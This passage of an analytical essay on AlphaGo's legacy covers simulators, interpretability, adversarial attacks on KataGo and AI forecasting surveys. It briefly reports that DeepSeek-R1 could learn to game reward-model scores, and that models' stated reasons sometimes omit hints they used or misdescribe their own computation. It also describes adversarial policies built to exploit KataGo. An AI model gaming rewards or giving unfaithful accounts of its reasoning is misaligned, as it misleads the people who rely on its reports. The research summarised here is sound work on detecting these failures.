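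These results disprove the claim that the learning method needed full information or an exact simulator to search with. But they don't answer Kambhampati's objection, because the games themselves were still perfect simulators for practice. OpenAI Five played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2 in ten months, which was possible only because Dota 2 is software and OpenAI could run thousands of copies at once.

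### Automatic checking of answers

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer even though nobody can simulate the process of finding it. DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in November 2025, writes proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software verifies every step. The network proposes steps, a search tries them, and the program learns from the proofs Lean accepts.

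AlphaProof had no opponent, so it lacked the self-adjusting difficulty of self-play, in which the opponent improves along with the program. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that in self-play your opponent immediately uses anything you discover against you. DeepMind instead supplied about 80 million problems, which a language model had translated from ordinary mathematical text into formal statements. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest of the competition. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof needed up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

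AlphaProof applied AlphaGo's method to a much more useful field than a board game, but it still had a perfect simulator. Lean computes exactly what remains to be proved after each step, much as the rules of Go determine the position after each move. People sometimes cite AlphaProof as an example of the method working without such a simulator, which is therefore only half right.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model whose paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, is further from AlphaGo. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned to reason through trial and error, using simple rules that calculated rewards without checking its reasoning steps. For mathematics, the rule compared the final answer with the correct one, and for programming, it ran the code on test cases.

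R1-Zero wrote a group of answers to each question, and training compared them with one another:

advantage = (this answer's reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes everything in the correct answers more likely and everything in the wrong ones less likely. On a 2024 American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, R1-Zero's success rate rose from 15.6% to over 70%.

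This is a much cruder signal than AlphaGo Zero's. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang gave an example of the problem with learning only from who won. Two equally good players meet in 100 games of 300 moves, and one wins 51 because it found a single better move. Training that reinforces all the winner's moves reinforces that one along with thousands that taught the program nothing. This can still work with millions of games, but AlphaGo Zero's search provided a better target for every move.

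Researchers have tried to give language models AlphaGo's kind of search, with little success so far. DeepSeek's team couldn't get it to improve their model steadily. Jang pointed out that AlphaGo's formula for choosing which move to explore depends on how often the search has already tried each one, but a language model will almost never produce the same line of thought twice. It is also hard to judge halfway through an argument whether it will succeed. He expected search to suit mathematics better than a business negotiation, and he didn't rule out that search would return to language models.

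### Simulators that a language model writes

Marcus had complained that AlphaZero needed a programmer to supply the rules of any new game. A language model can now write those rules as code. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a plain English description of a game and records of five games played at random. Gemini then wrote a simulator in Python, with functions for the legal moves, the result of each move and the end of the game.

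Gemini's first attempt at the code was often wrong, so the team turned the recorded games into automatic tests. If the code predicted a position that didn't match the record, Gemini received the error message and tried again. Once the code passed every test, or Gemini ran out of attempts, a standard tree search played the game using the code as its simulator.

The team tried ten games, four of which they had invented so that the games could not have been in Gemini's training data. Gemini wrote a correct simulator for all five games with full information. The search played about as well with these simulators as with the real game code, and it beat Gemini when Gemini chose moves directly. The games with hidden information were harder, because the program also needed code to guess the hidden information.

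| Game | Accuracy of the simulator on new games | Accuracy of guesses about hidden information | Calls to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadranto (invented) | 100% | 99% | 6 |
| Leduc poker (a tiny form of poker) | 99.8% | 100% | 4 |
| Bargaining | 98% | 100% | 23 |
| Hand of war (invented) | 98% | 94% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | Under 80% | Just over 50% | 500 |

Gin rummy has a complicated scoring procedure, and 500 calls weren't enough to get it right. By the earlier calculation, a simulator with 80% accuracy gets a ten-step lookahead entirely right only about 11% of the time. The program still beat Gemini at gin rummy, but mostly because Gemini often forfeited by failing to give a valid move. Overall, the program matched or beat Gemini at nine of the ten games.

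This weakens the part of the objection about known rules. If someone can describe a task's rules in a few pages, the lack of a ready-made simulator is no longer much of an obstacle. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra managed even without a description of the rules. But Lehrach and colleagues tested only games with short, exact rules, and nobody can write a few pages of rules that predict what a cyclist will do.

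### Tasks that nothing can check cheaply

The methods that followed AlphaGo did without most of the properties in the essay's list, though never all at once. They still had an easy way to find out whether an attempt had worked. MuZero and AlphaStar got this from the game itself, and AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1 got it from a checking program. With a medical treatment, an essay or a negotiation, people may have to wait months to find out whether it worked, or may never agree.

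To make the finished R1 helpful in ordinary conversation, DeepSeek trained it with scores from a second network, which had learned to predict which answers people prefer. The team used these scores for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because it found that longer use could teach R1 to get high scores without giving better answers. It is much harder for a model to get undeserved high scores from rules that check answers to mathematics problems.

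Some newer evidence comes from AI research itself. Jang used AI agents to run experiments on his rebuilt AlphaGo. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's 2026 summary, language models could already carry out experiments and tune a program's settings quite well, but they still struggled to choose the next question or abandon a dead end. A computer can score a change in settings within hours, while it may take months to learn whether a research question was a good one. This fits the objection, though it is one researcher's experience with one project.

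The lack of a simulator limited AlphaGo's method more than it limited AI as a whole, because a different method can still solve a task that has no simulator. DeepMind's researchers had suggested that AlphaZero's techniques might help predict how proteins fold, and Quanta Magazine described a hypothetical machine that would learn by playing folding as a game. DeepMind largely solved the problem in 2020, but its program AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, rather than from self-play.

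David Silver and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed a way to train agents without a simulator in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that language models had learned most of what human writing could teach them in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that further progress would have to come from experience. Their agents would act in the world over months or years and learn from measurable results. A health assistant might learn from a person's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results.

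This answers Finn's complaint in principle, because the real world is a perfect model of itself. But learning in the real world is slow and expensive, and the world can't be reset after a mistake. A health assistant that had to wait a day for the result of each attempt would need more than 13,000 years to match AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games. Ten thousand assistants that shared what they learned could do it in 16 months, but they would be practising on people. Silver and Sutton's proposal therefore depends on agents that learn from far fewer attempts than AlphaGo Zero did, or on companies that deploy a great many agents before they are fully trained.

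## Whether it mattered that AlphaGo could not explain itself

AlphaGo could calculate exactly what position a move would lead to, but it could not explain why the move was good. The journal *Nature* raised this problem before the Seoul match, in an editorial published when DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui in January 2016. According to *Reason*, the editors warned that a human "can hardly check its working", or verify its decisions before they take effect.

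The next month, *Go Google Go* (2016), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, compared AlphaGo with chess programs. When an ordinary chess program makes a surprising move, someone can find out why by going through the code. If AlphaGo made one, the post said, "we'll have no clue why." After the match, Horn wrote in the Irish Times article *We are on cusp of an exciting new age of innovation* that examining AlphaGo's network did not easily reveal its new strategies either.

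These writers complained that AlphaGo was a black box, but they didn't conclude that it was unintelligent. Horn even wrote that at Go the machine "thinks beyond a human". In his 2018 paper, Marcus listed poor transparency among the limits of deep learning, but his examples were financial trading and medical diagnosis.

*The Guardian* reported that AlphaGo Zero had derived thousands of years of human Go knowledge in three days. *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* (2017), a blog post from the Utrecht research group Responsible Intelligent Systems, replied that any such knowledge was "entirely implicit". The machine could not communicate it, and people could get at it only by playing against the machine.

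"It can't explain itself" can mean that a system can't give reasons in words, that people can't tell from its internals what produced a decision, or that they can't predict what it will do. A pocket calculator gives no reasons, but engineers know how it works and anyone can predict its answers. A doctor can give reasons, although nobody can find them by examining her neurons.

### Experts who can't say why

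If thinking required explaining every decision, many human experts would not count as thinking. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence and Go* quoted a researcher at Arizona State University who said that chess professionals can often explain exactly why they made a move, while Go professionals talk about general principles or even intuition. In *As machines become more intelligent, they also become unpredictable*, Hosanagar noted that we can't always know why a pilot pulled the controls instead of pushing them in turbulence, or why a doctor decided against a blood test.

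The London Review of Books (2016) called Lee Sedol's most famous move of the match against AlphaGo a moment of "apparently inexplicable intuition", and nobody took this to mean that Lee didn't understand Go.

A Go professional can still say something useful about most moves and answer follow-up questions, but AlphaGo could not, because its only outputs were moves and numbers. This would have been true whether or not its networks contained anything like an understanding of Go, so its lack of explanations is very weak evidence either way. Finding out required examining its networks or testing how it played in unusual positions.

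### Move 37

The best-known example of an unexplained move came in the second game, on 10 March 2016. AlphaGo's choice at move 37 surprised Lee and the commentators. According to Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose it. Fan Hui, who had been advising DeepMind, didn't understand the move at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how it fitted the rest of the game.

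AlphaGo was partly readable. David Silver looked up the program's calculations after the game, and the team could see that the policy network had rated the move as very unlikely for a human but the search had selected it anyway. This explains how the move was selected, but it doesn't give a reason that a Go player could use. The value network's judgment came from millions of weights, none of them labelled "territory" or "weak group", so people had to work out the Go reasons for themselves.

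Hardly anyone could have predicted move 37, but it was much easier to predict that AlphaGo would win. This is normal when one player is much stronger. If you could predict every move of a stronger player, you could play just as well. So people's failure to predict move 37 is, if anything, evidence of AlphaGo's skill.

### Game four

Three days later, AlphaGo made an equally puzzling move that turned out to be a blunder. It was replying to Lee's move 78, which Google DeepMind also gave a one in ten thousand chance of being played. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves. Michael Redmond, an American professional commentating in English, called Lee's move "really brilliant" (American Go E-Journal, *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4*, 2016).

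Hassabis tweeted that AlphaGo had thought it was doing well at move 79 and only realised its error at move 87. He then clarified that "thought" and "realised" referred only to the output of the value network, which was about 70% at move 79 and "dived" at move 87 (WGBH, *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores A Win Against Computer*, 2016).

By the next day Redmond had decided that Lee's brilliant move didn't work. Garlock's *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (2016) reports that leading members of DeepMind's team were still trying to understand why AlphaGo had responded so badly to it. A later analysis by the Go analysis company AI Sensei, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), supports Redmond's conclusion. It found that the newer program KataGo kept a comfortable lead in the same position.

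DeepMind had all of AlphaGo's weights and a running estimate of who was winning, but neither revealed the trouble in time in the game Lee Sedol won. Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol Finally Beat Google's AlphaGo at Go* noted that some of AlphaGo's moves during that game looked more like mistakes than strategies. But move 37 in an earlier game had looked strange too, and it turned out to be a strong move. People watching a program that plays better than they do can't easily tell a brilliant move from a blunder, so a trustworthy explanation would have helped.

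### Looking for chess concepts inside AlphaZero

Researchers later tested the Utrecht group's claim that nobody could extract the machine's knowledge except by playing it. They used AlphaZero's chess network, which had never seen a human game and so could easily have learned to judge positions in a way no chess player would recognise.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in the network. These ranged from simple ones, such as whether a player still has both bishops, to complicated ones, such as how well protected the king is. They took many of the concepts from the formula that the chess engine Stockfish used to score positions, and wrote 116 more.

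Each layer of the network turns a chess position into 16,384 numbers. For each concept, the team trained a *probe*, a simple formula that tries to recover the concept from those numbers:

predicted concept = w · z + b

Here z is the layer's list of numbers, and w and b are weights fitted on up to 100,000 positions from human games. A penalty pushed most of the weights in w to zero. The team kept the formula simple so that the probe would detect the concept in the network rather than compute it itself. They then tested each probe on positions not used to fit it.

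For concepts that take a range of values, the score was r², which is 0 for a probe that always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect one. In their 2021 preprint, McGrath and colleagues reported an r² above 0.75 for Stockfish's overall judgment of a position, from the tenth layer onwards in well-trained networks. Many concepts began to appear after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Probes trained on random labels found nothing, so the method didn't simply find a concept for any set of labels.

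The team also examined the probe's worst errors in predicting Stockfish's score. In 12 of these positions the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such a capture because its search will deal with it, but AlphaZero's network seems to have taken it into account.

The probes couldn't find every concept, and some concepts became harder to find as AlphaZero got stronger. A probe also shows only that the network's numbers are correlated with a concept. The network might be computing something else that usually accompanies the concept, or might not use the information to choose moves. McGrath and colleagues showed that much of AlphaZero's knowledge overlaps with ours, but their probes can't explain why it played a particular move.

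### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A probe can only find concepts that people already have. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people lacked, and gave move 37 as an example of such knowledge.

The team took the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred and a worse one from the same search, and looked for a list of weights v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

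v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(worse) at every step

where z is again the network's list of numbers for a position. If such a v exists, it measures something that the better plan has more of. (For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.) They kept only those that helped a second AI system learn to find similar moves and that contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones.

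The team then turned these concepts into puzzles for four grandmasters, all rated above 2600. Each player tried one set, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those positions, and then tried a new set based on the same concepts. The 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues gives the scores.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
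| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages are based on 12 puzzles per set for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The study was small and had no control group, and the second set may have been easier. Answers were also counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's move. But the result is still evidence against the claim that people could learn from the machine only by playing against it.

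One player found none of AlphaZero's plans in the four puzzles for one concept, then found two out of four after studying. In one of these puzzles, AlphaZero's analysis included giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop to get a better position, which goes against what chess players normally learn. The teaching didn't always work. Another player solved a puzzle before studying the concept behind it, then missed AlphaZero's move in a later one.

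AlphaZero never put any of this into words. The grandmasters had to infer the ideas from examples, and the researchers found those ideas hard to name without oversimplifying them.

### How a bad Go player beat a superhuman program

The best evidence that these programs can fail to understand something important comes from KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned mainly through self-play, as AlphaZero did, and plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs solely to beat it. Each attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

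The first attacker beat a version of KataGo that played without search by getting it to pass too early. The team blocked this trick with a simple rule and trained another attacker. This one lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. The second attacker kept winning even when KataGo searched far more than superhuman play requires.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
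|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two rows come from only 50 games each. At ten million simulations, KataGo would need more than an hour per move even on expensive home hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

The attacker played Go so badly that human amateurs beat it easily. A Go expert on the team studied its games, learned its method and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

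For most of the game, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. Often the estimate fell only one move before KataGo lost the ring of stones, a more extreme version of what had happened to AlphaGo in game four. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that the network can't detect when it has gone all the way round a ring, so it may count the same empty points several times and treat the stones as safe. This is a hypothesis, but Wang and colleagues found a few places inside the network that responded very differently when they broke the ring by changing a single stone.

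KataGo knows a lot about Go that amateurs don't, but it lacks a simple idea that they learn easily. Saying that it "understands" Go suggests that it has both kinds of knowledge, because people who have the first usually have the second. McGrath and colleagues found human concepts in a network that needed them to win its training games. Rings rarely come up in normal Go, so KataGo could usually win its training games without learning about them. This supports Marcus's warning, based on the altered *Breakout* games, that an impressive result can hide how little a network has learned about unfamiliar situations.

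### Trying to fix it

Wu added ring positions to KataGo's training, and the original attack stopped working. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others by training new attackers.

| Defence | New attack | KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-picked ring positions | A bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
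| Training on hand-picked ring positions | Getting KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | The final attacker's version of the ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | A separately trained attacker's ring | 512 | 81% |

The second defence protected the program against attacks it had already seen, which won only a few per cent of their games. But the separately trained attacker, which used less than 5% as much computing as the defended program, could still beat it. The new rings looked much like the old ones to a human, who could defend against them about as easily.

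For the third defence, the team replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. Ring attacks beat this program too. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspected that self-play was the problem, because a program that only plays itself may never meet an opponent that exploits its weaknesses.

These experiments are better evidence about reliability than about intelligence. KataGo's average result against strong opponents was a very poor predictor of its worst result against an opponent looking for a weakness. More search and more training helped, but neither made the program safe from new attacks.

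### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Unlike AlphaGo, language models can explain their outputs in fluent English, but the explanations may not describe how the models produced those outputs. McGrath and colleagues had already distinguished an explanation that reflects a network's computation from "some alternative rationalisation".

For a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into questions and examined cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

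Another Anthropic paper from 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school, which didn't match the computation they had traced.

These results show that adding a language model to AlphaGo wouldn't necessarily have explained move 37. The language model might have produced a convincing Go lesson that had nothing to do with why AlphaGo chose the move. The results are for particular models, now more than a year old, and they don't show that a model's stated reasons are always wrong.

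### Why opacity is no comfort

AlphaGo's inability to explain itself didn't make move 37 any weaker. What a system can do to the world depends on the quality of its decisions, which can be very good even if nobody understands them. A machine with no insight into its own decisions could therefore still be dangerous.

If anything, opacity is a reason for concern, as *Nature*'s editors saw in January 2016. People who can't check a decision in advance have to rely on the system's record, and KataGo shows that a record can hide a serious weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before they did. They found the weakness by training an attacker over many games, and the only consequence was that KataGo lost games of Go. They warned that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving cars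 could be disastrous. In those settings, people would need to find the flaw before anyone exploited it.

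## Whether AlphaGo's narrowness showed that general AI was far off

To estimate when general AI will arrive, you need to know how much work is left and how fast researchers are doing it. AlphaGo's narrowness was good evidence that a lot of work was left in 2016, but it gave no information about the speed. Many of the people who called AlphaGo narrow also said that general AI was decades away, as if the second claim followed from the first.

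### What "showed nothing" means

The claim that AlphaGo showed nothing about the distance to general AI has an exact meaning in probability. Call general AI "near" if it arrives within 25 years of the Seoul match, and "far" if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule,

odds on "near" after the match = odds before × P(result | near) / P(result | far)

The fraction is called the *likelihood ratio*. If AlphaGo's result was just as likely whether general AI was near or far, the ratio is 1 and the result was not evidence for either. Suppose, as an illustration, that someone started with odds of 1 to 3, a 25% chance, that general AI was near.

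| Likelihood ratio | Odds on "near" after the match | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 to 6 | 14% |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 2 | 2 to 3 | 40% |

With a ratio of 1, this person stays at 25% and has no new reason to worry or to feel reassured. If they also believe that general AI is decades away, that belief must come from something other than AlphaGo.

The right ratio depends on which fact about AlphaGo you use. Almost everyone expected a Go program in 2016 to be narrow, including people who thought general AI was 20 years off. AlphaGo's narrowness rules out only the possibility that AlphaGo itself was the general AI. Even ruling out every scenario in which general AI arrived in the first year changes very little. If the 25% is spread evenly over 25 years, that removes one percentage point and leaves 24/99, or 24.2%.

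But AlphaGo also won years ahead of most forecasts, using existing techniques. Surprises like this should be more common if the remaining problems are easier than researchers think, so the ratio for this evidence is plausibly above 1. Nobody can measure it, and Hanson would have put it close to 1, because he thought one team's leap in a narrow product was weak evidence about broad systems.

### The missed Go forecasts

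In 1997, a few months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go, but it took only 19. Forecasts from people in the field were better but still wrong. Krakovna said in Future of Life Institute's *Are humans dethroned in Go?* (2016) that many experts had not expected AI to master the game in the next decade. Conn wrote in March 2016 that most AI researchers would have said the same only a few months earlier. Brundage pointed out that a few people had come much closer.

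AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked when a program would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they had played. Some people wrongly cite this as another missed Go forecast, but the survey took AlphaGo's success as given. It noted that AlphaGo had probably played 100 million games against itself, while Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his life. AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games were still about 98 times Lee's total.

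The Go forecasts that were wrong are a reason to distrust confident dates in general. Researchers had decades of tournament results for computer Go and a clear definition of success, neither of which exists for general AI, and most of them still got the timing badly wrong. Forecasts can also be too early, as enthusiasts' forecasts for self-driving cars were. So the Go forecasts should have made people less certain about general AI, whether they had been sure it was near or sure it was far off.

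### Etzioni's survey

Etzioni had better grounds for his forecast than AlphaGo's narrowness. When Scientific American asked why he thought human-level AI was at least 25 years away, he cited a survey of fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who are honoured for their long records in the field.

The association sent the survey to 193 fellows in March 2016, the month of the Seoul match, and 80 replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Its only question began with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence: a mind "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. It ended, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

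| Answer | Share | Fellows | Window ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 | March 2026 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 | March 2041 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 | Never |
| Never | 25% | 20 | Never |

Etzioni told Scientific American that he had asked when there would be a computer "as smart as people are in the broad sense". That is a much lower bar than the survey's. A fellow who expected human-level AI in 20 years and superintelligence in 30 would have answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni would have counted that answer as support for his forecast.

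The question also didn't ask for probabilities, so someone who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence within 25 years could reasonably have given the same answer as someone who saw a 1% chance. Stuart Russell, who was worried about AI, also chose "more than 25 years". In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review, he and Allan Dafoe criticised Etzioni's use of the survey.

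Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, noted that the respondents included leading researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig. He still thought the question was too ambiguous and the four answers too coarse to support many conclusions.

The first window closed in March 2026, and the fellows seem to have been right about it. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported a poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026, in which only 5.9% said that superintelligence already existed. But 22.3% said that AGI already existed, meaning a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. AGI is closer to what Etzioni said he had asked about, and researchers now disagree about whether it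 exists.

Being right about the first ten years is also weak support for "decades", because people who expected superintelligence in 2035 and people who expected it in 2100 would both have been right so far. If someone had spread a 25% chance evenly over the 25 years and learned nothing else, then after ten years without superintelligence they should give about 17% (15/90) to the remaining 15. In fact they would have learned a great deal more, because those ten years also produced language models.

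### What larger surveys found

Etzioni was responding to Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013 and first published in 2014. Its 170 respondents gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance of *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning a computer that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Walsh pointed out that the largest group of respondents, 72 people, came from a conference on general AI, and that people at such a conference might be expected to think general AI was coming soon.

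Walsh put the same question to 200 authors from mainstream AI conferences in early 2017. Their median answer was 2061, 21 years later than the earlier group's, despite AlphaGo and other progress in between. He also asked several hundred readers of an online article about Libratus's victory at poker, most of them presumably not experts, and their median was 2039. The experts may have been right to be less impressed by games, but the survey can't show this because the two groups differed in many other ways.

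AI Impacts' 2016 survey, led by Katja Grace, was more careful than Etzioni's. According to MIT Technology Review's *Experts predict when artificial intelligence will exceed human performance*, 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted replied. Grace and her colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly, as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked for the same forecast in several ways and got very different answers.

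| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| When is there a 10% chance that machines can do every task? | In 15 years |
| When is there a 50% chance that machines can do every task? | In 40 years |
| How likely is it that machines can do every task in 40 years? | 30% |
| When is there a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation? | In 90 years |

Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations shouldn't be later than the date for tasks. It was 50 years later. Writers could quote the 90 years to argue that general AI was far off, or the 10% chance within 15 years to argue that it was near. The surveys show how uncertain researchers were, but they are much less useful as a source for any particular date.

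The survey also recorded how common Etzioni's view was. Grace and her colleagues asked what people misunderstood about AI, and 74 researchers answered. Thirteen said that people underestimated the distance to AGI at the current rate of progress, and nine said the same of the distance to general, open-ended abilities. Only two said that people overestimated the distance to strong AI.

One set of questions used a method of Hanson's to estimate the missing speed. Each researcher said how long they had worked in their subfield and what fraction of the way to human-level performance it had come in that time. For example, a researcher who had worked on computer vision for 20 years might say that it had come a tenth of the way. At the same rate, the rest would take another 180 years. Hanson had found that this method gave much later dates than asking for a date directly. The method gives a better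 argument that general AI was far off than a list of things AlphaGo couldn't do, because it includes a rate of progress. But it assumes that the rate stays constant, and progress in computer Go had just sped up.

AI Impacts has repeated the survey three times. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the combined estimates of when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task.

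| Researchers answered in | Even chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Between 2016 and 2022, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero, and the date in the surveys moved by only two years. It then moved by 12 years in one year, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers as a group seem to have treated the game results as weak evidence about general AI and the language models as strong evidence, though this is a guess because different people answered each time. We also can't tell from the surveys how much AlphaGo's victory had changed researchers' views, because the first survey came after it.

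Etzioni's 25 years, counted from his October 2016 interview, end in 2041. The most recent date in the series is 2042, so researchers who answered in 2024 gave his forecast roughly even odds of being right, under a stricter definition than his. The date for every occupation was still 2098. Only about 10% of those invited replied. People at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less in the conferences and journals AI Impacts sampled from.

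### Two abilities that Etzioni said were missing

In 2016 Etzioni also named specific things that AI couldn't do, which makes his case easier to check. One was doing well on an eighth-grade science test. His institute offered a $50,000 prize for the best program, and more than 780 teams worked on it for several months. None scored above 60%, though the questions were all multiple choice. He called this "a realistic and quantitative assessment of where we are today".

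Etzioni also thought the programs had got as far as they did by making educated guesses. For example, a question might be whether a plastic spoon, a wooden fork or an iron bat conducts electricity best. A program can find that "iron" appears with "conductivity" in documents far more often than "plastic" does, and choose the bat without understanding what electricity is.

In September 2019, less than three years after the interview, the Allen Institute announced that its own program, Aristo, had scored over 90% on New York State's eighth-grade science exam. The result covered only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, and the questions differed from those in the prize competition. Much of Aristo's improvement came from language models trained on large amounts of text, and none came from anything like AlphaGo's self-play.

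It is less clear when AI gained the other ability, reading a chapter of a book and answering questions about it. In January 2018, programs from Microsoft and Alibaba matched the human score on a Stanford reading test, but the answer to every question was a phrase in a short passage, so a program only had to find it. Etzioni still held in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (October 2020) that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, did not understand a sentence the way a 10-year-old does. By May 2023, Anthropic's Claude could take in about 75,000 words at once, the length of a novel, and answer questions about them. So 2023 is a reasonable date for the chapter test, about seven years after Etzioni proposed it.

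These programs may have passed without real understanding, in which case their success is weak evidence about general AI. But that would also weaken the original argument. If a program can pass the science test while being nowhere near general intelligence, then the failure of programs to pass it in 2016 was poor evidence of how far away general intelligence was.

### Etzioni's warning signs

Etzioni returned to the question in a February 2020 essay for MIT Technology Review. *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces the essay in full with a critic's comments. Etzioni asked what signs would warn us that superintelligence was close, and called them "canaries", after the birds miners used to detect dangerous gas. In the terms used above, a canary is an event with a high likelihood ratio.

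He denied that success at Go, poker or the shooting game Quake 3 was one. He repeated his argument that people had done most of the work, and said this was why moving from one narrow challenge to the next took years. He added that AlphaZero had not substantially broadened its scope since 2017. This was true of AlphaZero, but the year before he wrote, DeepMind had published MuZero, which also learned Atari games. The critic partly agreed with Etzioni, calling rapid progress in games "evidence, but not nearly conclusive evidence" that human-level AI was coming soon.

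Etzioni proposed four canaries:

- **AI that formulates its own learning problems.** A person who wants to drive decides to take lessons, notices that parallel parking is going badly and practises it. In 2020, people did all of this for machines.
- **Self-driving cars that drive as well as people.** These have to cope with rare situations, such as someone in a wheelchair crossing the street.
- **AI doctors.** Reading scans isn't enough, because a doctor also interviews patients and consults colleagues.
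- **Real conversation.** Etzioni told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa didn't know. A substantive dialogue on a rich topic would count as a canary.

The conversation canary has the clearest outcome. ChatGPT could hold such dialogues by the end of 2022, less than three years later. An earlier hint came from GPT-2, a 2019 language model. A commenter on the critic's post noted that it had raised the best score on questions like the one about the trophy from 63% to 71%, while humans scored about 92%. The first canary is harder to judge, since Jang found in 2026 that language models could run experiments but still struggled to choose the next question. For driving and medicine, Etzioni required a machine to match people across the whole job, so partial success doesn't count.

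This list is a large improvement on "AlphaGo can only play Go", because its author said in advance what would change his mind. It still rests on his judgment of which abilities matter. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) proposed a more systematic method, in which experts diagram which milestones lead to others. By this method, winning at Go would be an important sign if many other abilities also required what DeepMind needed to win, however narrow the winning program was.

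Waiting for canaries also has a drawback, because the more an ability depends on general intelligence, the better it works as a sign but the later it is likely to come. Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that important technologies often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up". If so, an expert's sense that general AI is decades off is weak evidence that it is. A MetaFilter reader fairly objected that Yudkowsky supported this with only a couple of anecdotes, since many things that seemed decades away really were.

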